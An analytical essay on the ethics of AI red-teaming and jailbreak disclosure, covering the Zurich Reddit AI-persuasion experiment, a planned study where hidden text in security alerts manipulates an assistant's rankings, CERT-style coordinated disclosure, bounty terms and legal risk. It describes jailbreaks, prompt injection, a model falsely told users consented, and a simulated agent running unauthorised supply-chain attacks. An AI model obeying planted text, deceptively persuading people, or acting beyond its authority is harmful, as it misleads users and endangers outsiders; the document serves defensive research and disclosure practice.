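From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich used AI accounts to test whether they could change people's minds on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where users invite others to argue them out of an opinion. The forum's users didn't know about the experiment, whereas participants in a private experiment at least know that it exists. The Decoder counted 1,783 comments from the AI accounts. Users awarded them 137 "deltas", the forum's mark for a reply that changed someone's view, or about one for every 13 comments.

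404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports that the accounts posed as a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Willison (2025), in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, notes that researchers reviewed the comments before posting them, so a person must have approved these claims. The African news site iAfrica reported that the researchers' instructions to the AI said Reddit users had given informed consent. If that is right, the researchers falsely told the model that they had consent, presumably so that it wouldn't refuse. That comes close to a jailbreak, although it isn't clear that the model would have refused without the claim.

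The researchers admitted breaking the forum's rules but argued that the importance of AI persuasion to society justified the study, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users scrapped study after backlash*. They said they had considered users' safety and tailored arguments only to each person's broad characteristics. Their draft, as iAfrica reported it, claimed that the AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones and that no user had voiced suspicion that an AI wrote them.

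The argument about importance has some merit. If AI accounts can pass unnoticed and change minds, the public should know, and a laboratory study may not show how people behave in a real debate. But the result is less informative than it looks, because researchers can't tell from it how much of the persuasion came from the arguments and how much from the invented life stories. A user who changes her mind because a supposed assault survivor disagrees with her, for example, is responding to false testimony.

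The moderators objected that there were better methods. They told Retraction Watch (*Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, 2025) that OpenAI had tested persuasion on a downloaded copy of the forum, without experimenting on people who hadn't consented. This doesn't fully replace the experiment, because a copy can't show whether a live conversation changes anyone's mind. A private forum of volunteers would come closer, if they knew that some of the other members might be AI. In *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias (2025) of the Coalition for Independent Technology Research called the experiment unethical without qualification, though their title makes clear that they don't oppose experiments as such.

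According to Ho (2025) in the Washington Post, the university confirmed that its arts and social sciences ethics committee had reviewed a research project on reducing political polarisation, in which one of four studies used chatbots in online forums. But the moderators complained that the researchers later began tailoring the arguments to individual users without seeking another review. A committee can only assess the plan it is given. The analyst-team lab should remember this, because its own plan changed when its pilot produced a working bypass.

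The moderators filed a complaint with the university and asked that the study not be published. Reddit's chief legal officer announced formal legal demands against the researchers. The university told Engadget that it would investigate and review how it assesses such projects, and that the researchers had decided not to publish (*Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments*, 2025).

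None of this could put things right with everyone. The people who replied to the accounts can at least find out what happened, but others only read the threads, and some may still remember a machine-generated story from a fictional assault survivor. Nobody can debrief these readers or ask whether they want their data back. Before running an experiment in a public place, researchers should work out how they would find the people they misled, and run it somewhere else if they can't.

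An AI agent, which uses tools to take actions as well as producing text, can also affect outsiders when nobody intended it to. In AISI's simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks. These attacks go through software that other organisations use, so outside a simulation they could have harmed companies with no connection to the test.

The lab has to make sure that an agent can't leave the test, because telling it to stay isn't reliable. The agent must have no route to the internet and no passwords that work anywhere else, and the test must not include company names or addresses that might turn out to be real. Before the session starts, somebody should check the isolation by trying to get out. The lab also needs a person who watches the session and can cut the power, and a list of people to call if something escapes.

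Minnesota's fourth patch shows why the behavior a study is testing should not also be its safeguard. A maintainer accepted the patch into the code, and it was harmless only because the researchers had made a mistake. If analysts' vigilance were the only protection against a planted attack on a hospital's computers, a study that found poor vigilance would also have caused a break-in.

### Running the analyst-team study

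The lab can design the study to avoid most of these problems. Analysts work on computers with no outside connection and see replayed rankings from the pilot. Every alert concerns an invented company, and the hidden intrusion leads to a dummy file. In the first version of the study, the analysts can't chat with the assistant, so no live model is running. If the lab later wants them to chat with it, the lab can run an open-weight model on its own machines and plant an instruction to give alerts about one imaginary printer a low rank. Safeguards wouldn't block that instruction, so the lab wouldn't need to bypass them. The developer can separately measure how well its safeguards stop a real attack.

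The lab recruits analysts individually, and managers don't learn who took part or how anyone did. Everyone receives a statement along these lines:

> You will work with a partner and an AI assistant that ranks alerts. Its rankings may be wrong. We will explain some parts of the study only at the end, and you may then ask us to delete your data. You can stop at any time and will still receive full payment.

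A randomly chosen half of the pairs also learn that the lab has arranged some of the errors. Both statements are true, and comparing the two groups shows how much the extra information changes people's vigilance. If the effect is small, the lab and others can be that frank with everyone in future. A large effect would suggest that a security team could improve its defences by telling its analysts what to expect. Some sessions should contain only sound rankings, so that the lab can see how often each group raises a false alarm.

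Before the first session, the lab writes down its conditions for stopping. A session ends if either analyst asks, or if the experimenter sees that one of them is seriously upset. The whole study pauses if any traffic leaves the test network, if the pilot's wording leaks, or if, say, two of the first ten pairs are still troubled a week later. The study ends once the planned number of pairs have taken part, even if the result is close to significance, because every further session deceives two more people and repeatedly checking the data makes a false positive more likely. Someone outside the team decides whether a pause becomes permanent, since the researchers will want to finish.

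The debriefing takes place on the same day, with time for questions. The experimenter shows the analysts which alert mattered, where the assistant ranked it, and how text hidden in an alert can change a ranking, but doesn't need to reveal the wording used. Analysts who missed the alert should hear that the lab arranged the ranking to mislead them, and that one session is little evidence of how good they are at their jobs. They should also hear that the assistant they use at work may be reliable on most days, but an outsider might be able to influence it in the same way. Otherwise they may return to work and either trust it as before or ignore it altogether.

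Early participants could warn colleagues who haven't taken part yet. The lab can ask participants not to discuss the study until a stated date, or test everyone from the same employer within a day or two. It shouldn't delay the debriefing for weeks just to prevent such warnings, even though the APA code allows a delay until data collection ends.

Withdrawal is more complicated with two analysts, because a recording of one person's decisions also contains many of the other's. If one analyst withdraws, the lab should delete her actions and anything she said, even if this makes her partner's session useless. Before the study starts, the lab should explain this to both analysts and tell them the date by which it will have removed their names from the data, because after that it can't identify which data to delete.

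## Whom to tell, when, and how much to publish

Even if the analyst-team lab uses only replayed rankings, it still has a wording that jailbreaks assistants from several companies. The lab has to decide whom to tell, how soon, and how much of the wording to publish. Researchers who find software flaws face the same decisions and have three broad policies to choose from.

Under full disclosure, a researcher publishes everything without waiting for the company that made the product. Users can take precautions immediately and the company faces pressure to act, but attackers get the details on the same day. Under non-disclosure, the researcher never tells the public, and may not tell the company either. Attackers learn nothing from the researcher, but they may find the flaw themselves while users keep trusting the product. Under coordinated disclosure, the researcher first tells those who can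 fix the flaw, and publishes after a fix or an agreed period.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe coordinated disclosure as a hard-won compromise between researchers and vendors. They also warn that when reporting breaks down, some researchers will publish in full to get attention, retaliate or force a rapid fix. Publicity can protect people before a fix arrives only if they can do something about the flaw. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* warns that publicizing a problem without offering a specific remedy can give attackers the advantage until one exists.

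### The CERT process for software

CERT/CC is the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. It has taken reports of software flaws since 1988, and its process is the usual model for coordinated disclosure:

1. Report. A researcher reports the flaw to the vendor, meaning the organisation that makes the product, or asks CERT/CC to help. If the vendor has a history of threatening people who report flaws, CERT/CC's *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* suggests that a coordinator could pass on the report anonymously.
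2. Verification. CERT/CC checks the information and decides whether to take the case, as CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process* explains.
3. Notice. CERT/CC contacts the vendor and describes the flaw.
4. Embargo. CERT/CC typically sets this at 45 days from the first attempt to contact the vendor, unless it negotiates another date with the reporter.
5. Fix. The vendor develops and tests a patch, with CERT/CC's help if necessary. Where possible, they privately send it to downstream vendors, whose products contain the same flawed component. The reporter can confirm that it works.
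6. Public advisory. CERT/CC gives the flaw a CVE identifier, a number in a shared public catalogue, if it needs one. It then publishes a Vulnerability Note, in which CERT/CC prints any statement from the vendor word for word.

The embargo ends on schedule even if there is no patch. If a vendor doesn't reply, CERT/CC tries to alert downstream vendors, sends the vendor a reminder and publishes, so a vendor can't keep a flaw secret by ignoring the report. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* allows earlier or later publication if, for example, attackers are already using the flaw, the threat is especially serious or trivial, or a repair requires changes to an established standard.

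Other researchers wait longer. *ChainAgent* (2026) describes a tool that finds chains of flaws in web applications. Its developers withheld their own announcements for at least 90 days after first notifying the software's maintainers. A longer embargo gives vendors more time, but CERT/CC observes that leaks become more likely as an embargo lengthens and as more parties join it. If each party had a hypothetical 1% chance of leaking in any week, the chance of a leak over 13 weeks, or roughly 90 days, would be about 12% with one party and 48% with five.

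CERT/CC has long distinguished between announcing a flaw and publishing an attack. Government Technology, a trade magazine, reported in 2000 that CERT/CC would publish flaws after 45 days but continue to withhold exploits, the programs or examples that show how to use a flaw.

*CAROL* (2026) has a more finely graded disclosure policy. CAROL is a tool for fuzzing, which means feeding a program unexpected inputs until something breaks. It produced 120 records of defects, and the researchers decided how to disclose each defect based on the worst outcome they observed. They classed 73 as simple crashes. Of these, 42 are in public bug trackers with inputs that reproduce the crash, and 31 remain under embargo at a vendor's request. The other 47 could corrupt memory or expose information, so the researchers reported them only privately. The paper still names the program, version and type of defect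 for all 120, so readers can see what the tool found without being able to exploit the most serious defects.

### Where jailbreaks differ

Attempts to adapt this process to AI go back several years. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) argues that people reported AI harms in an ad hoc way and that machine learning needed its own version of coordinated disclosure. The software disclosure process fits jailbreaks poorly in at least four ways.

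**A fix may block one jailbreak but not the method behind it.** A developer who receives a jailbreak can train a model or filter to recognise its wording, and may honestly announce a fix while a paraphrase still works. In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon and elsewhere told leading AI developers about an attack before publishing it. The attack used strings of text that a program had generated. The developers could block the strings they had seen, but the paper also explained how to generate more. The early notice was still worthwhile because it gave developers time to start on a broader defence, but blocking the examples didn't make the method safe to publish.

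Google has given a similar reason for not running a disclosure programme for jailbreaks, saying that fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute this because some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing only a few examples. For instance, a developer might have a language model write many variations on each example and train a classifier on all of them. Anthropic's work on "many-shot" jailbreaking, which exploits very long prompts, offers some support. By the time the company published the attack in 2024, it had told other developers and greatly reduced the attack's success by screening and altering prompts before they reached the model.

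If Barton-Cooper and Gleave are right, a researcher should privately give the developer several working examples, because one may not reveal the pattern. Their argument also weakens the case for long embargoes, since a developer that can train a classifier quickly doesn't need many months. However, blocking a class of jailbreaks works only if the developer defines the class correctly. The classifier will miss the next variation if the definition is too narrow and block honest requests if it is too broad.

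**One method may affect several developers.** If the same wording defeats models that four companies trained separately, no company can transfer the case to another, and each has to repair its own model. Software vendors can often trace a shared flaw to a common component. *Protocol Prying* (2026) reports six flaws in the systems that phones and computers use to send files to nearby devices. The researchers reported two of them to Samsung, which found that the faulty code came from Google and transferred the cases there.

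A researcher who reports a jailbreak to one company can't assume it will warn the others. *FLARE-AI* (2026), which audits 12 AI flaw-reporting systems, finds that groups that receive reports rarely share them with others who need them. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, CERT/CC can review reports that arrive through the FLARE-AI tool and arrange disclosure with all the affected developers.

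Even with a coordinator, the developers will finish their fixes at different times. If three fix the flaw within two weeks and the fourth does nothing, publishing the method exposes the fourth company's customers. Waiting indefinitely would let the least careful company decide what the public may know. It is probably best to set one date for announcing that the flaw exists and to decide separately about publishing the method and the prompts.

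Nobody can patch copies of an open-weight model after they are released, so delaying publication until a fix reaches them is pointless. A published prompt may work for as long as people use those copies.

A short embargo on a jailbreak prompt for an open-weight model makes sense if it gives services that host the model time to add a filter. Many people use open-weight models through somebody else's website or app, where they can type but can't retrain anything, and a prompt could help an attacker there a great deal. An attacker who can retrain the model hardly needs the prompt. In his talk, Davies said open-weight models are about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

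**Outsiders may be unable to verify a fix.** A researcher who reports a software flaw can usually install the patch and try the attack again. A fix to a hosted model is harder to check because the model runs on the developer's computers, its answers vary, and the developer can change it without notice. Suppose a partial repair cuts a prompt's success rate from 40% to 5%. A researcher who tries the prompt ten times has a 60% chance of seeing only failures. She would need 59 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success, and by then the developer might have suspended her account.

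A retest with the original wording can't show whether the developer has blocked the jailbreak method or only that wording. The researcher could hold back a few of the variations she already has, try them after the repair, and then hand them over, just as machine-learning researchers test a model on data it has not seen in training. This slightly delays full disclosure to the developer, so it suits a moderate flaw better than an emergency. She should get the developer's permission for the retest.

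One advantage of hosted models is that a developer can update them for everyone at once, so a researcher doesn't have to wait for users to install a patch before publishing. Users of other software often take months to install one, and remain exposed after the public advisory.

Despite these differences, the case for telling developers privately still holds, because they can't repair flaws they don't know about. But the differences undermine the assumption that the details become safe to publish once the embargo ends.

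### What a paper can leave out

A researcher who has told the developers still has to decide what to put in the paper. It is easier to decide about each kind of information separately.

| What the researcher releases | What defenders and replicators gain | What attackers gain |
|---|---|---|
| Existence of the flaw | A reason to take precautions and question the developer | A sign that searching may pay off |
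| General category | Enough to look for related flaws and change working practices | A narrower search, if the category is new |
| Success rates | A measure of the problem and a baseline for testing repairs | A guide to the weakest model |
| Method | Enough to rebuild the attack and design a defence against the whole class | Enough for a skilled person to rebuild the attack |
| Exact prompts | An exact check of the result | A working attack that takes little skill |
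| Harmful outputs | Evidence that the answers really were harmful | The dangerous content, with no need for a jailbreak |
| Code | Cheap replication and tests on new models | Automation, possibly on new models too |

A researcher can nearly always publish the first two kinds of information. The public has a strong claim to know that a product has a flaw, and most categories of jailbreak are already in the literature.

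It is harder to decide whether to publish success rates for individual models, because readers need them to compare products and attackers can use them to choose a target. A pooled rate helps attackers less but can hide a negligent developer among careful ones. It makes sense to pool the figures during an embargo and to separate them afterwards if the comparison is the purpose of the study, as it was for FAR.AI's leaderboard.

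The only people with a good use for the exact prompts are the developer, who can receive them privately, and the few researchers who want to replicate the result. Those researchers can ask for the prompts, provided that somebody checks who they are and how they will store the material. An independent team could also run the prompts and publicly confirm the reported rates. Readers would then have to trust both teams, which is less than full openness but much better than relying on the original team's word alone.

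Harmful outputs have the weakest case for publication. If a jailbroken model has written good instructions for a weapon, printing them does harm even after every developer has fixed the jailbreak. Instead of printing the outputs, the paper can report how experts graded them and how often the experts disagreed.

Code is the most contentious material to publish. The ChainAgent researchers kept their tool's code private because it could make attacks easier to find, but this also makes it harder for outsiders to check how well the tool works. Withholding a prompt makes little sense if the researchers release a program that produces equally good ones. Data files need the same care, since a full transcript of a test contains the prompt. If the analyst-team lab released its alerts so that others could repeat the experiment, it would first have to remove the planted text.

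### Recent choices

Several recent ethics statements show how researchers divide up this material. Their decisions are often better than the reasons they give.

Owiredu-Ashley (2026), in *ADVERSA*, withheld the prompts that had beaten three companies' models but notified none of the companies, on the grounds that the general approach was already well known. This is a good reason to name the approach in the paper but a poor reason not to notify the companies, because a developer may know about a category of attack and still not know that its latest model is vulnerable. The ethics statement also says that the exact wording was withheld because it could help attackers. If so, it could probably have helped the developers too, and emailing them would have taken little effort. Owiredu-Ashley also released the testing framework while acknowledging that people could use it to probe models systematically,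 so withholding the prompts gives less protection than it seems to.

te Lintelo, Wu and Picek (2026), in *Large Language Lobotomy*, put publication first because their attack exploits a common design in open-weight models, whose copies nobody can recall. They released their code but not the altered models. They are right that an embargo could not have protected copies already in circulation. They also argue that the added risk is low, since anyone who can run the attack could already remove the safeguards by retraining. But their own statement points out that retraining takes substantial computing power and data and that their method doesn't, which means that it could help people who can't afford the alternative. Nor does the impossibility of patching old copies explain why developers shouldn't hear first, because they could use the time on their next model. The ethics statement doesn't say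 whether anyone told them. Withholding the altered models mainly stops people who can't run the code, a modest but real benefit.

For *Automated jailbreak attack targeting multiple defense strategies* (2026), researchers notified OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic on 21 January 2026, before submitting the paper, and released their prompt templates with the harmful requests removed. Telling all four developers was right because the attack works on models from more than one company. However, the disclosure process was still under way when they submitted the paper, and telling a developer first is useful only if it then has time to act. Removing the harmful requests also gives little protection, because a template works with many requests and an attacker already has one in mind. The researchers were more careful with the models' answers, which they encrypted so that only reviewers could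 read them.

In *Refused in Chat, Written in Code* (2026), a study of coding assistants, the researchers told the affected providers about the flaw and left out the exact prompts, harmful outputs and full transcripts. They argue that describing the structure of the problem helps developers build better checks. This is the most coherent of the four approaches, because the people who can fix the flaw hear about it and the paper omits what an attacker could copy directly. However, the omissions make the study harder for other researchers to replicate.

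A researcher could also describe a universal jailbreak without releasing it, by naming the known techniques it combines and reporting how often it worked on each model. The usual reason would be that every technique is already public, which is only partly convincing because the combination can still be new. But FAR.AI found working attacks on two leading models by combining public techniques at random, so a list of techniques gives an attacker little help against weakly defended models. The list could help more against a well-defended model, where few combinations work, and in that case the researcher should withhold it as well as the prompt.

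### When any one researcher can publish

A researcher deciding alone may not be the only person who has the jailbreak. As CERT/CC puts it, "If one person can find a vulnerability, somebody else can, too." In 2016 the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described this problem as the unilateralist's curse. Several well-meaning people can each take an action that affects everyone, without the others' agreement, and each relies on an uncertain estimate of whether it would do good. The person with the most favourable estimate then decides for the whole group, and that estimate is more likely than the others to be too high.

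Suppose that ten labs have found the same jailbreak, that publishing it would do more harm than good, and that each lab independently has a 90% chance of judging this correctly. The chance that a particular lab publishes is only 10%, but the chance that at least one does is about 65%. This can happen even if every lab is careful, and the labs that keep quiet can't undo the publication.

One remedy is to consult others before acting. Suppose each lab asks two independent outsiders, who are also right 90% of the time, and publishes only if at least two of the three judges approve. The chance that a particular lab wrongly publishes falls from 10% to 2.8%, and the chance that any of the ten does falls from 65% to about 25%. If publishing the jailbreak would do more good than harm, consulting also raises the chance that a particular lab publishes it, from 90% to about 97%.

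Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg also suggest that people who can't consult each other should allow for the curse when they judge their own estimates. A researcher who thinks publication is barely worthwhile should consider that others may have the same jailbreak and have decided not to publish it. She rarely knows whether they have. Other people's silence is informative only if they had something to publish, and they may be silent because they signed a confidentiality agreement.

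The calculation also assumes that the judges make independent mistakes. Academic labs all gain from publishing, so they may all be biased toward it, and asking two more labs would then help less than the figures suggest. Developers are biased toward silence. If all the affected companies had to agree, the decision would rest with the most pessimistic judge instead of the most optimistic, and that judge would also have a product to protect. The outsiders should be people who gain nothing from either publication or silence, such as a security researcher at another university who isn't working on the same attack.

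The unilateralist's curse applies mainly to actions that are hard to reverse, such as publishing a dangerous prompt. If a researcher overestimates a trivial jailbreak and reports it privately to the model's developer, the only loss is the hour someone spends reading the report. One researcher's judgement should therefore be enough for a private report, but several should agree before anyone publishes a working attack.

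The curse also weakens the excuse that a researcher might as well publish a jailbreak because somebody else soon will. If ten labs all reason this way, the first to publish makes the prediction come true for the others. The prediction can still be right, and a researcher who expects a leak should help the developers fix the flaw quickly, but her expectation doesn't justify publishing the jailbreak herself.

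### A release plan for the analyst-team study

The lab's first task is to report the wording to every developer whose model the wording defeats, before any analyst takes part. This is urgent because the debriefing will teach every analyst that text hidden in an alert can change the alert's ranking, and some will tell their colleagues, as they should. The lab will then no longer fully control who knows about the problem. The experiment uses recorded rankings, so a developer's quick fix can't spoil it, and the lab has no selfish reason to wait.

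The plan then runs as follows:

1. On the first day, the lab sends all the developers the same report. It contains the exact wording, several variations from the pilot, the date and version of each test, and the number of failures as well as successes. It also mentions how easily the lab found the wording. The doctoral student stops testing.
2. On the same day, the lab tells them that it will announce the problem in 45 days. It will extend this to 90 for a developer that is working on a repair and explains why it needs longer. If a developer hasn't replied within a week or so, the lab asks CERT/CC for help.
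3. During the embargo, the lab can give security teams a general warning about planted text, without naming the products or revealing the wording. Teams can respond by checking a random sample of low-ranked alerts.
4. When a developer reports a fix, the lab asks for permission to test it with a few variations that it held back, and hands those over afterwards. If the developer refuses, the lab describes the fix as unconfirmed.
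5. At the end of the embargo, the lab announces which products it tested, the general category of the flaw and which developers have reported a fix. This may direct an intruder towards a product that still has the flaw. But a developer that has had 45 days' warning, and could have asked for more time, shouldn't be able to keep its customers uninformed.
6. The paper, which will probably take longer than the embargo anyway, reports the results about people in full. It includes the replayed rankings without the planted text, how many analysts noticed the manipulation, how many raised false alarms, and the questions the lab asked them. For the bypass it gives a success rate pooled across models and a short account of how the lab found it.

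The exact wording, the variations and the student's transcripts stay out of the paper and its data files. Other researchers don't need them to repeat the experiment, because the replayed rankings are the same for everyone. If a journal wants evidence that the bypass was real, the lab can ask an independent team to check it in private. It should do the same if a reviewer doubts the pooled success rate.

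The team also needs a rule for its own members, any of whom could post the jailbreak's wording online. Before the first report goes out, they should agree that any member may privately report a problem to an affected developer without asking the others. This protects a student who thinks the supervisor is withholding a report of a serious flaw. Releasing the wording should require agreement from the whole team and from an outsider who will not be an author, so that one enthusiastic member can't decide for everybody.

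Two events would change the timetable. If intruders are already using the wording, the lab should tell the developers and announce the general problem immediately, since security teams need to start checking and withholding the warning no longer protects them. If the wording leaks but there is no sign of misuse, the lab should still bring the general warning forward. It shouldn't confirm that a text circulating online is genuine, because attackers would then not need to test it.

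## Reporting channels, confidentiality terms and legal protection

In its release plan, the lab assumes that someone at each company will read its report. Rich Barton-Cooper reported the jailbreak that drew chemical-weapon guidance from SpaceXAI's model in October 2025. He emailed screenshots of several harmful answers to the safety address that the company's bounty rules give for model issues. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, he got only an automated reply, so he had no sign that anyone had read his report.

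A researcher who emails SpaceXAI about a flaw and gets no reply can't tell whether someone read the report and fixed the flaw or nobody opened the email. So he doesn't know whether to wait, try another route or warn somebody else.

### Where a jailbreak report can go

Anthropic has the most reporting channels. Under its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), it pays for new universal jailbreaks that get its model to answer a set of harmful biological questions. Researchers apply through a form. Successful applicants sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) and join the programme on HackerOne, a company that runs bounties for others. They receive the questions and free access to a version of the latest model with its current classifiers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe the bounty as also covering chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, but the March 2026 terms name only biological threats.

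Anyone who prefers not to join can report universal jailbreaks on the same subject through the open form in Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* (2026). After its dispute with the US government over Fable 5, the company also opened a channel for cyber jailbreaks in that model. The rules of Anthropic's ordinary security bounty exclude other jailbreaks but give an email address for reporting them.

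OpenAI runs two programmes that are easy to confuse. In March, OpenAI (2026) launched a public Safety Bug Bounty for reports of how its products could be misused. Jailbreaks are out of scope, although the company may reward a flaw outside its listed categories if it leads directly to harm and has a specific remedy. In July, OpenAI (2026) turned a temporary biology bounty into a permanent private programme and doubled the top reward to $50,000. In the temporary version, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), participants had to find one prompt that, in a fresh chat, would get answers to all five of the company's questions without triggering its moderation.

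The other three companies offer much less:

- Google started a dedicated AI bounty in October 2025 and pays up to $20,000 for attacks that change a victim's account or data. It excludes both jailbreaks and prompt injections, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, and asks people to report them through the feedback functions in its products.
- Meta rewards privacy and security flaws in its language models, such as ways of extracting training data, with a minimum of $500 when it pays at all. It lists no route for jailbreaks. The scope was much the same in July 2025, when Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025) compared the companies' programmes.
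- SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, directs jailbreaks and prompt injections to the address that Barton-Cooper used.

The table compares the routes that accept some kind of jailbreak report.

| Route | Scope | Entry | Pay | Publishing and warning other developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, biology bounty | Universal jailbreaks on biological threats | Application and NDA | Up to $35,000 | Only with Anthropic's consent, even after a fix |
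| Anthropic, public form | Universal jailbreaks on biological threats | Open | None offered | No NDA mentioned |
| Anthropic, cyber channel | Cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 | Open, no NDA | None | Publication after agreeing the timing; free to tell other affected developers |
| OpenAI, biology bounty | Universal jailbreaks on biological threats | Application and NDA | $50,000, less for partial success | NDA covers prompts, answers, findings and communications |
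| Google, product feedback | Individual answers | Open to users | None | No NDA to sign |
| SpaceXAI, email | Jailbreaks and prompt injections | Open | Outside the bounty | No NDA to sign |

These reporting channels suit the analyst-team lab's finding badly. The lab's wording sits inside an alert and manipulates the assistant that reads it, so it is a prompt injection that also contains a jailbreak. Anthropic's cyber channel would accept it if Fable 5 is one of the affected models; otherwise the lab would have to report it by email. Google's bounty excludes both prompt injections and jailbreaks. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty accepts planted text that hijacks a user's AI agent into doing something harmful, but only if it works at least half the time. If the lab's wording works in 40% of attempts, it doesn't qualify, even though an intruder who planted it in five alerts would have about a 92%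 chance of succeeding at least once, assuming the attempts are independent.

OpenAI's threshold has a practical reason. Google's bounty team explains in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* (2024) that when staff can't reproduce a report, they don't know whether the report is wrong, they are doing something wrong, or the attack works about once in a hundred tries. Researchers can help by stating how many attempts failed. But a success rate that makes reports easy to check is a poor guide to danger when an attacker can keep trying.

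### Barton-Cooper and Gleave's complaint

In their August 2026 essay, Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that many developers have no official channel for reporting jailbreaks, that those with one usually impose confidentiality with no end date, and that developers grade the severity of reports about their own products.

The first charge is mostly right. They tried Google's feedback functions and found a thumbs-down button with labels such as "Offensive/Unsafe". The button lets users complain about an answer but not explain the method that produced it, and nobody acknowledges the complaint. Google also has a form for reporting unlawful content, but warns that it may take no action. Neither is suitable for reporting a universal jailbreak that yields weapon instructions.

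They overstate the problem by claiming that a researcher outside the bounties has nowhere safe to send a jailbreak about biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic's public form is an exception for biology, and the company was already accepting reports in May 2025 of universal jailbreaks found on social media and other public platforms (Anthropic, 2025). But it introduced the form without promising a reply, a deadline or legal protection, so the researcher may end up in much the same position as Barton-Cooper.

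The criticism of the confidentiality terms is stronger. A participant in Anthropic's biology bounty may reveal that the programme exists and she belongs to it. She may not reveal a jailbreak outside the programme without express consent, even after Anthropic has fixed it. Anthropic may use, share or publish what she submits indefinitely. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asks in the essay why anyone would sign an NDA to tell a company what is wrong with it, especially when they may not get paid.

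Barton-Cooper and Gleave say it is legally ambiguous whether participants may tell a second developer that the same jailbreak works on its model. Anthropic's terms, read literally, forbid it. But in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025), which covers ordinary security flaws, Anthropic encourages researchers to report a shared flaw to every affected organisation and promises never to restrict such reports. It would be odd for Anthropic to protect warnings about ordinary security flaws more firmly than warnings about biological weapons, and it may not have intended to. A researcher should get a written answer before she signs the terms. If she already has a jailbreak that works on several models, she should tell the other developers before signing.

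Anthropic alone decides what counts as a success, using an internal rubric. A low grade saves the company a payment, but $35,000 is little to a large developer, and the embarrassment probably matters more. OpenAI requires a single prompt to get answers to all five questions, which leaves less room for argument, though somebody still has to judge whether the answers are good enough. Disputes also arise when researchers have contacts at the developers. Gleave reports that developers listen to FAR.AI but contest its severity ratings, decide alone when to update their safeguards, and don't guarantee that they will act.

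The essay also suggests that developers may ignore reports out of fear of liability. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that a company might avoid documenting its models' risks because the record could help somebody sue it for negligence. As further evidence, Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that OpenAI testified in April 2026 for a bill that would have limited liability for mass harm, though it later retreated. This shows that the worry exists, but not that it explains why any particular report went unanswered. Ignoring an email is also a poor way to avoid a record, because the sender has a copy, and a court might well think worse of a company that received a detailed warning and did nothing.

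Both men do the kind of research they want developers to welcome. Barton-Cooper has found universal jailbreaks in several families of models, and FAR.AI tests models for developers, including OpenAI, and for governments. They would benefit from year-round paid bounties and from a new body that employs outside specialists. But Gleave is criticising companies that hire his organisation, which makes the criticism somewhat more credible. Anyone can check the main facts by reading the companies' terms.

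### The developers' case for secrecy

Developers have good reasons to keep some of this material secret. If a jailbreak gives useful help with a biological weapon, an attacker can use the published method immediately, but the people it endangers can do almost nothing with it. Secrecy can still make sense after a repair, because rewording the prompt may make a "resolved" jailbreak work again.

Anthropic also forbids participants to reveal its test questions or details of its classifiers. If the questions leaked, attackers would know what to ask, and the company would have to write new ones. Details of the classifiers could help attackers even more. AISI's testers found universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 while they could read the safety monitor's reasoning, which ordinary users can't. Vetting applicants is reasonable for the same reason. Anthropic said in 2025 that it kept its bounty invitation-only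 so that it could give timely feedback on submissions.

None of this justifies hiding how many universal jailbreaks outsiders found in a model or how long the company took to fix them. Customers and governments could learn a lot from these figures, while attackers would learn very little. A developer can fairly pay a researcher to delay publication, but permanent silence about a repaired flaw mainly protects the company's reputation. Google had a good slogan for its bounties in 2024, "we buy bugs, not silence", and asked only for reasonable notice before publication, but unfortunately the bounties didn't cover jailbreaks.

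Google gave three reasons for that exclusion. A jailbreak typically affects only the user's own session, so its impact on users is hard to assess. The company rewards the first person to report a flaw, but it is hard to decide when two jailbreaks are the same. There may also be infinitely many jailbreaks for any model, and stopping them all may be impossible.

The first reason holds when a chatbot insults the person who tricked it, but not when that person is an attacker seeking help with weapons or cyberattacks that would harm others. Duplicates are a real problem, since researchers could submit the same trick in a hundred wordings and expect a hundred payments, but Google could accept reports without paying for them. The last reason would apply equally to ordinary software, since no company can find every flaw in that either, yet Google pays for reports of software flaws.

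OpenAI once took a similar view. In its rules on Bugcrowd, another bounty platform, it described model safety problems as unsuitable for a bounty because they were not discrete bugs that it could directly fix. It took reports of them through a separate form. OpenAI now pays $50,000 for a jailbreak that beats a fixed biology test, so there is a workable way to define success, at least for narrow and dangerous subjects. Google itself planned in 2024 to fund selected researchers to study jailbreaks and find ways to classify them.

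### Legal exposure

A researcher who reports a jailbreak may be admitting to a breach of contract. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that trying to get harmful answers violates developers' usage policies. The most likely penalty is a suspended account, which can end a university project even without legal action.

In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 forbids accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding authorised access. The Supreme Court narrowed the second prohibition in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), holding that a person exceeds authorised access by entering parts of a system that are off limits to them, not merely by using permitted access for an improper purpose. Somebody who types a jailbreak into an ordinary chat window arguably hasn't entered an off-limits part of the system. This argument is weaker for a researcher who opens a new account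 after the company has banned her.

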